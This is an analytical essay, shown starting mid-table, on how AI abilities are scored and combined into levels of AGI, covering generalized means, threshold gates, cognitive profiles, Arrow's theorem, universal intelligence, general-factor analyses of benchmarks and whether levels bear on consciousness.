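| General knowledge | Explaining the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around flight routes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding to a list of numbers and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
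| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but the total alone doesn't show which abilities improved. Nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and none comes from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

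The framework lists tasks rather than fixed questions, and people grade the systems themselves with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but it also makes the totals depend on judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different scores. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted twice as much as each of the other domains, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 percent.

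Adding up points is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own view of intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine that is ultimately limited by its weakest parts, yet in a sum, extra points for mathematics are worth as much as extra points for memory. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage, and that this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They call the total a convenience that "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the profile with it.

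A high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another, except at 100 percent, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore require every ability for AGI and use the average only to describe a system's progress towards it.

Compensation also happens inside AI systems, which complicates scoring. A developer can make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and feeding it a project's whole history. A search engine can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that the workarounds are expensive, break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and make systems look more general than they are. Someone who wants to know what a system can do today might reply that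 a successful workaround is an ability. Under that view, a system could earn points on a memory test that allows notes, even if it would get none under the researchers' approach.

### Stricter averages

If a mind is limited by its weakest part, the average should fall sharply when one ability is missing. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores in this way with a family of averages called generalized means. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

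AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is much closer to the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) takes its place. With scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score, 10, so a high result requires a high score in every ability.

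Fourati's main measure is the average of AGI_p over all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range.

| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58, close to Hendrycks and colleagues' total of 57. His main measure lowers the score to 24, which makes AGI look much further off. On the same measure, the system with perfect scores in nine domains and no memory storage would score about 38 percent instead of 90.

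These low scores come mostly from the zeros. In the earlier example of a system at the 95th percentile on nine abilities and the 20th on one, the geometric mean is 81 and the harmonic mean is 69, so the system stays at Competent under all three averages. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001. The published figure of 16 depends on that number. The result is 16 if he first converted the scores to proportions between 0 and 1, but about 10 if he used scores from 0 to 100, as in his formula. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39.

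A score is a poor measure of progress if it more than doubles when a system goes from zero to barely above zero on one ability. Fourati presents this sensitivity as an advantage. He imagines a "GPT-6?" identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30 percent. His measure rises substantially, while the ordinary average rises by only 3 points. Which formula is better here depends on how much the missing memory holds back the other abilities, and neither was fitted to evidence about that.

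Fourati's evidence is that his scores resemble results on hard benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to the 24 percent he gives the model than to 58 percent. GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to his 7 percent. But a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions. Easier puzzles could have brought GPT-5's result close to 58 percent, so the resemblance doesn't validate his measure.

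The same choice of how to combine scores arises within each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning because it did well at most parts but couldn't infer a hidden rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the parts would be 19 percent with their weights and 5 percent with equal weights. For GPT-4's general knowledge, the ordinary average is 80 percent and the geometric mean is 6 percent, because the model had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history but none for culture. It would be strange to conclude that GPT-4 had almost no general knowledge, since someone who doesn't recognize celebrities can still know chemistry. A failure of memory is more limiting, because someone who can't retain anything new will struggle to learn a job. Strengths can offset weaknesses more in some domains than in others, so one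 exponent for all of them is unlikely to be right.

### A separate threshold for each ability

A scheme can allow for these differences by setting a separate minimum for each ability. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes this for a scale of autonomous AI that runs from AAI-0, for narrow systems that need human oversight at every step, to AAI-4, which he equates with AGI. He groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold in every family, which he calls passing the "level gates". In symbols, a system is at level ℓ if

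F_f ≥ θ_(f,ℓ) for every family f

where F_f is the system's score in the family and θ_(f,ℓ) is the minimum for that family at that level. The system must also stay above the threshold when testers vary the questions and conditions somewhat.

If the thresholds are the same for all families, this is the rule that every ability must qualify. Different thresholds make it more flexible. If a designer required the 90th percentile for reasoning but only the 15th for memory, the system in the ten-ability example would be Expert. A designer who thinks memory is essential could require the 90th percentile for both. Designers still have to judge which weaknesses matter, but the thresholds make that judgement explicit, so critics can object to a particular number. The scale is also guaranteed to be cumulative if no threshold falls from one level to the next.

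Chojecki defines a system's score in a family as its worst result on any of the family's sets of tests. This prevents a developer from reporting only the tests its system does best on. But adding another set of tests can never raise a system's rating, and one badly designed set that no system can pass would keep every system off the higher levels. Whoever decides which tests belong to a family would have a lot of power over the ratings.

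AAI-4 also adds a different kind of requirement, sustained improvement without human help. A system that equaled people at every task but never improved itself would not reach AAI-4, although it would be an AGI by most other definitions. Chojecki gives no numerical thresholds, analyzes no data and rates no systems, so the gates outline a scheme that is not yet complete.

### Profiles without an overall level

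DeepMind's 2026 framework divides cognition into ten faculties and reports a system's standing on each separately, with no overall level. Burnell and colleagues call this set of standings a cognitive profile. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

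Under the protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, come in several formats and range from easy to very hard for people. They should be private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages with an estimate of their uncertainty.

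Testers still need a rule for combining results within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events, knowing how to do things and remembering to carry out a plan at the right moment. Burnell and colleagues say testers could combine the results of all the tasks or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. A profile can therefore hide unevenness within a faculty, just as an overall level hides unevenness between faculties. But a reader could still see from the profile that the system in the ten-ability example is weak at memory.

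People also tend to end up with an overall verdict when they interpret a profile. Burnell and colleagues describe three ordered categories. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. A system's category therefore depends on its weakest faculty. The system in the example would be in the lowest category, as it was under the strictest of the three rules.

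The weakest faculty matters so much because of a hypothesis that people need all ten faculties to handle the full range of everyday tasks. Burnell and colleagues find this theoretically plausible, since a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty affects real work. Their choice of faculties also affects the result. They measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, while Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of their total score. A slow system could therefore be above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still score below 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

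The three profiles in the 2026 paper describe imaginary systems. To help fill the gaps in testing, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. From March 17 to April 16, 2026, contestants designed tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an entrant called zxsimon reports that he and a partner won the prize for executive functions. A test like theirs could supply part of a real system's profile once a representative sample of people has also taken it.

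### What the impossibility results rule out

Another approach avoids scores altogether. Each test ranks the systems from best to worst, and a rule combines the rankings into one, much as an election combines voters' preferences. This has the advantage of not assuming that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

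- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Whether A or B comes out ahead depends only on how each voter ranks those two, not on any third candidate.
- No single voter always determines the result.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They concluded that combined rankings are especially sensitive to adding irrelevant models. Their project BenchBench covers eleven benchmarks that combine rankings and seven that combine scores. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in which models they ranked higher, the more its results shifted after trivial changes.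 This is a problem for a test of AGI, which has to include very different tasks to measure generality.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of formal logic. The voters are three measures of a model's performance: accuracy, response time and output length. Shorter times and outputs count as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
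| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so majority voting can't pick a best model.

Averaging the ranks avoids circles but breaks the condition about third candidates. On a world history test with 15 models, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead, although neither its results nor Claude's had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of 57 subjects, and voting circles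 in 51.

Those counts make the problem look worse than it usually is, because the researchers were searching each subject for an example. When they tried thousands of combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. Rankings were more often consistent when the measures were similar. They were always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81 percent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

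Arrow's first condition explains the difference. His theorem covers rules that must work for every conceivable set of rankings, and real rankings often follow a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking while meeting Arrow's other conditions (the first two also require an odd number of voters):

- The models can be lined up, for example by size, so that each measure has one favorite point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
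- Any group of three or more models can be split so that every measure puts one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
- Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

A ranking can be consistent without any of these patterns. The researchers examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking was inconsistent. The researchers tested measures such as accuracy and speed rather than cognitive abilities, so their results don't show how often rankings by memory, reasoning and vision would conflict. The theorem would apply to those rankings too, if a scheme had to handle every possible combination of them.

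Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to levels with fixed thresholds, because they use more than rankings. A system is Expert at memory if it reaches the 90th percentile of people, however many other AI systems do better, so adding a new model can't change an existing model's level. But these levels require the assumption that the 90th percentile for memory counts as the same achievement as the 90th percentile for reasoning, while Arrow's theorem doesn't assume that different voters' preferences can be compared in this way. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out levels of AGI, but it does mean that their designers can't avoid comparing different abilities by relying on rankings alone.

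### Is one level still a useful summary?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison and can't define a property of a machine, partly because there is no agreed way to combine abilities. This objection is sound against a claim to have found a system's one true level, but weaker against a level used as a convention. There is no uniquely correct way to combine prices into an inflation rate either, but the rate is useful because statisticians publish the list of goods and their weights. Similarly, if the designers of a scheme published its abilities, thresholds and combination rule, critics could recalculate the level with a rule they preferred.

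A summary leaves out less when the abilities it covers are more closely correlated. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, a single statistical component accounted for 67 percent of the variation in results across benchmarks but only 32 percent across individual tasks. A single number would therefore be a fair guide to which of those agents did better on whole benchmarks, but a poor guide to whether one of them could do a particular task. These percentages don't establish whether the component represents a general intelligence.

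A single level is most defensible when a system reaches it under every reasonable rule. If all ten abilities are between the 60th and 80th percentiles, the system is Competent whether the rater requires that level on every ability, on 90 percent of them or on average. When the rules give different levels, the difference is worth reporting. For the system in the ten-ability example, "Expert on nine abilities, Emerging on memory" is only a few words longer than "Competent", and an employer who reads it will know not to rely on the system's memory.

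## Is there one intelligence to rank?

A published rule can turn a system's many results into one level, but some critics doubt that there is a single quantity for it to measure. They object that abilities vary independently, that generality depends on which tasks a tester chooses, that tests measure skill rather than the ability to learn new skills, and that choosing the tasks is a social judgement. The scores of existing AI models provide some evidence on whether there is a single quantity, because they show how strongly different abilities are correlated.

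### Minds that don't form a line

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of two errors. One was reification, or treating an abstraction such as a test score as a thing inside the head. The other was ranking, or arranging complicated variation along a single ascending scale. Each error makes the other easier, because if intelligence is one thing, people can have more or less of it.

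Psychologists who compare species have had a similar dispute. In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that their colleagues still relied on the ancient idea of a ladder of nature, with fish near the bottom and humans at the top. Researchers compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if these were stages on the way to a human. But evolution branches, so a living rat is not an ancestor of a living monkey. AI development also branches, so AlphaFold, for example, is not an early stage of ChatGPT.

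One system can still be at least as good as another at everything, so neither argument rules out every comparison. Ranking systems only in such cases gives a partial order. The table gives three imaginary systems' percentiles among skilled adults.

| System | Language | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91st | 91st | 91st |
| B | 99th | 99th | 60th |
| C | 95th | 93rd | 92nd |

C ranks above A regardless of how much memory matters compared with language. The partial order doesn't rank B against either of them, since B is better at two abilities and worse at the third. If every ability had to reach DeepMind's thresholds, A would be Expert and B only Competent, although B is better than A at two of the three abilities. A higher level can guarantee a higher minimum, but not better performance on every ability.

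A partial order can rank two systems more often when abilities are more strongly correlated. If n abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems was better at all of them would be 2^(1−n), which is one in two for two abilities and about one in 500 for ten. If each pair of abilities correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the chance for ten abilities would be 18 percent. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 46 percent.

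Adding more properties makes it harder to rank systems in this way. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes psychological profiles that would cover traits such as calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy). One model may be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. A partial order that included both properties could not rank them, even if one model were ahead on every conventional test.

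### Generality and the choice of tasks

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI by nine conditions, which include succeeding at a broad range of tasks, learning new ones, benefiting from earlier experience and coping with altered versions of a task. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how the tester scores performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources the system may use. Majumdar concludes that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning unless the speaker specifies all of these.

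The basic point is sound, because changing the mix of writing and mathematics tasks in a benchmark can change a system's level. But several of Majumdar's theorems prove less than their titles suggest.

His theorem on the "relativity of generality" compares two tests, each made up of a single task. The system does one task well and the other badly, so it passes one test and fails the other. This proves that whether a system counts as general can depend on the tasks in the test. But nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality, and the proof doesn't show how often two broad tests would disagree.

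In another theorem, Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system if there is some task it can't do. His proof adds more of that task to the mix. Suppose the rules allow a system to fail 5 percent of the time. If it never failed on the original mix, the added task would have to make up more than 5 percent of the new mix to disqualify it, which is not an arbitrarily small change. If it already failed 4 percent of the time, just over 1 percent would be enough. A small change can therefore disqualify only systems that are already close to the limit.

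Majumdar also considers every possible mix of a fixed set of tasks. A system's lowest average score across these mixes equals its score on its worst task, because the least favorable mix contains only that task. He concludes that no AGI can be independent of the mix. But a system that scored at least 90 percent on every task would average at least 90 percent on every mix. Its rating would still depend on which tasks were in the set, but not on how often each came up.

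The theorem on robustness contains an error. Suppose a system must do about as well as before on at least 95 percent of tasks after a tester alters them. Majumdar claims that the system fails this requirement if it does worse on any share of the tasks, however small. But a system that does worse on only 1 percent still passes. The proof works only when the requirement allows no failures.

Finally, Majumdar argues that no program could correctly decide for every system, by examining its code, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can settle such questions about the behavior of every possible program. However, the theorem covers programs that may run forever, while his systems have limited resources. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester can run the system on all of them. Levels of AGI rely on tests of behavior anyway, not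 on inspecting code.

A designer can answer the valid part of the objection by publishing the tasks and their weights. Zhou and colleagues' ability scores reduce the problem further because they don't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Someone still has to choose which abilities to measure.

### A score for every possible task

A tester has to count some tasks more than others to rank systems, because all systems would get the same average score on a test that included every possible task and weighted them equally. Suppose a system is given the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one, which can be 0 or 1. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so either prediction is right half the time. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this reasoning to learning in general.

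Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to choose the weights without relying on human culture. Shane Legg later helped write DeepMind's Levels of AGI. He and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
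- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit.
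- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up over all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward is limited to 1.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. A simple program that remembers which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it can learn a little in a great many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has observed and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

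Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, even though a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward this preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for measuring intelligence. One reason to doubt this weighting is that an environment a short program can describe may not matter to anyone, while a hospital or a law firm would be so complex that it counted for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If they didn't, the measure would be a poor guide to human-level AI.

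The weights also depend on the choice of "reference machine", which the formula does not show. This is the idealized computer that runs the programs, and a program's length depends on it much as a text's length depends on its language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent P earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the game, and agent Q earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the game. On one machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the game takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. P then scores about 0.106 and Q scores 0.05. On a machine where the game takes 3 bits and the maze takes 5, the scores are reversed.

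Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two agents ranked as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Any two machines can simulate each other using a fixed translation program, which limits how much program lengths can differ between them. But even a 10-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

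Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can affect scores, using a slightly broader version of the measure. They take the first action that the usual form of AIXI would choose, then pick a machine that gives 99 percent of the weight to an environment where this action earns nothing forever and any other first action earns the maximum forever. On this machine, the usual AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine makes its score almost the highest possible.

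Hutter helped propose the measure as free of subjective criteria, but eight years later he and Leike called it "entirely subjective". The machines in their proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say nobody should regard them as natural. However, researchers haven't found a way to identify natural machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

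Their paper also shows a limit of the partial order. Suppose two agents behave differently in some situation. An environment can recreate that situation, then give the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the first one does and nothing to an agent that acts as the second does. Another environment can do the opposite. If every environment counts, neither agent does at least as well as the other in all of them. A partial order can therefore rank agents that behave differently only after people have limited which environments count.

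### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, but one learned it in 10 rounds and the other in 10 million. A test of skill gives them the same score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the first is more intelligent, because intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills and skill is only the result. He wants testers to account for a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has already seen. With enough built-in knowledge or experience, a system can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle new ones.

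Psychologists disagreed about this long before modern AI. Legg and Hutter quote an early definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child learns quickly but can do much less. They conclude that the answer depends on how long the person being tested has to learn.

One of their examples shows how time can change a ranking. An agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2 points, and then earns 1 point in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 it leads 936 to 900. A tester who stopped at 100 rounds would rank the first agent higher, even though the second is better for a job that lasts 1,000.

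This objection applies to DeepMind's levels because a developer could raise a system's level by training it on every task in the benchmark. DeepMind's researchers propose adding new tasks and testing learning separately, which would help. But a single level doesn't show whether a system learns quickly or has had a lot of training.

Skill still matters to people who use AI. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses will prefer a system that learned from a million examples to a less accurate one that learned from a hundred. Efficient learning matters more if the hospital expects new diseases. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all there is to intelligence.

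Ranking systems on a single scale would still be difficult if we measured efficiency instead of skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) describes Chollet's measure as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. The paper treats generality as a matter of degree and acknowledges that researchers can measure these quantities in different ways. A system might also learn languages quickly and games slowly, so the tester would still have to choose which tasks to include. Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and proposes comparing general AI with people who start from similar built-in knowledge.

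### Who decides which tasks matter?

Every scheme includes some tasks and leaves out others. The OECD includes physical abilities, while DeepMind does not require them. Both choices are defensible, but no experiment could show which is correct.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI worsens six traps, including the "Illusion of Consensus" and "Presuming Value-Neutrality". They want researchers to be specific about their goals and to accept that several can be worthwhile. A level of AGI defined as "90th percentile" sounds like a plain fact, which can conceal somebody's choices about which tasks and people to include.

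What counts as cognitive is also a matter of judgement. In *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that many researchers who study biological intelligence doubt that its cognitive aspects can be separated from its other aspects and reproduced in a machine without a body. If they are right, a scheme that leaves out physical tasks may miss part of the ability it is meant to rate.

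But a measurement can depend on values and still be accurate. A driving test reflects a social decision that parking matters, but whether a learner can park is a fact that examiners can agree on. Similarly, people can disagree about whether an AGI must be able to write fiction and still agree on how well a system writes it. Morris and colleagues also say openly that they want tasks that people value. The objection is stronger against a developer that chooses its own tasks and keeps them private, because nobody else can see what it decided to value.

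### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explains the pattern. If he was right, ranking people on a single scale would at least partly reflect a real ability.

Researchers often look for g with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores. Versions of g from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and g helps predict education, health and job performance.

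These findings show that g is a reliable summary, but not that it is a single ability in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses 60 chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. All the tests will correlate positively even though no process is general. Other researchers have suggested that abilities help one another to develop, which would also produce positive correlations.

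### Do AI models have a general factor?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected published scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available, mainly because older models had never been run on the newer benchmarks and developers had stopped reporting scores on older ones.

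His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. The table shows how much of the variation the first component explained.

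| Models included | Number of models | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the effect of release date | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| From September 2024, without GPQA Diamond | 4 | 64% |

The 90 percent figure is partly an effect of time. Gould imagined analyzing ten years of data on unrelated quantities, including his age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese. Because they all increase, a single component would explain most of the variation without meaning anything. AI scores also increase with time, because developers try to make each model better than the last. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the test.

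He removed this effect by subtracting a straight-line trend over time from the scores on each test. The first component still explained 77 percent of the variation, so models that were good for their date on one test tended to be good for their date on the others. To check whether this could be chance, he shuffled the scores on each test among the models thousands of times. The first component was much stronger in the real scores than in the shuffled ones. Even among the seven models of each period, shuffled scores rarely gave a first component above 58 percent.

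The "fall" in his title is less certain. Krakauer attributes the drop from 92 to 77 percent to specialization, as developers began to use different designs and train their models for particular uses. But his shuffling test shows only that there was a general factor in each period, and doesn't test whether it weakened. With seven models in each group, a few unusual ones could account for much of the change. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink, which can weaken the correlations even without specialization.

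The 64 percent figure comes from four models on four tests, too few for the shuffling method. Krakauer sees a possible second factor in these data, separating models that reason at length from those that rely on knowledge, but says it needs more data. In the larger samples, no second factor passed the shuffling test.

Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what remained. Seven of the ten pairs of tests then correlated negatively, and the average over all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But removing the component itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had nearly equal weights in it, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If those scores vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/4, very close to the −0.24 he found. The negative average is therefore not evidence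 that one ability improves at the expense of another. There may still be clusters among the tests, since advanced science and competition mathematics remained positively correlated.

An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a first factor that explained about 66 percent of the variation among 591 models. Its much larger sample makes it the stronger evidence for a general factor. Ilić and Gignac called the result "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Their interpretation supports Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it.

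### What a common factor would show

A strong common factor would make ranking models more reasonable. If benchmark scores correlate at about 0.8, a model that is clearly better on one test is likely to be better on others, so a partial order can rank many more pairs than if abilities were unrelated. A single score would also summarize well how the tested models differ.

A general factor would be a poor summary of an individual model's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 percent in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 percent in memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet the best model is very good at mathematics and can remember almost nothing. An ability that every model lacks can't affect the factor, because the models don't differ in it. A general factor among AI models is therefore compatible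 with the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

The factor also has no built-in human level. On Krakauer's scale, Llama 2 Chat scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 score 100. These scores only place the models between the weakest and strongest in his sample, and adding a stronger model would lower most of the other scores. His five main tests are written problems in academic subjects and programming, so they can't show whether the factor extends to vision, social skills or learning over several weeks.

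A common factor could have several causes. The models may share a general problem-solving mechanism, but larger models may also do better at everything because their developers spent more on training. Most models learn from similar text, and developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Training many models on mathematics alone could help separate these explanations. Improvement on unrelated tasks would be evidence of a shared mechanism, while improvement only in mathematics would make it more likely that the common factor reflects developers improving many separate abilities at once.

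## Can levels measure consciousness?

Tests of mathematics, memory or coding show what a system can do, but not whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. People often confuse two objections to AI levels. One is that levels of ability do not measure consciousness, which is true of DeepMind's levels whether or not consciousness comes in degrees. The other is that consciousness has no levels, so no scale could rank it. That objection matters only to someone trying to build a scale of consciousness.

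### Why the Levels of AGI leave it out

Morris and colleagues' levels rate what a system can do, not how it does it, so they don't require consciousness or sentience, the ability to have feelings. A Superhuman rating is therefore not evidence of experience. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, but hardly anyone thinks it has feelings. A newborn baby would fail almost every cognitive test that an unskilled adult can pass, yet nearly everyone believes that babies feel pain. A company cannot use an AI system's level to judge whether its treatment of the system could harm it.

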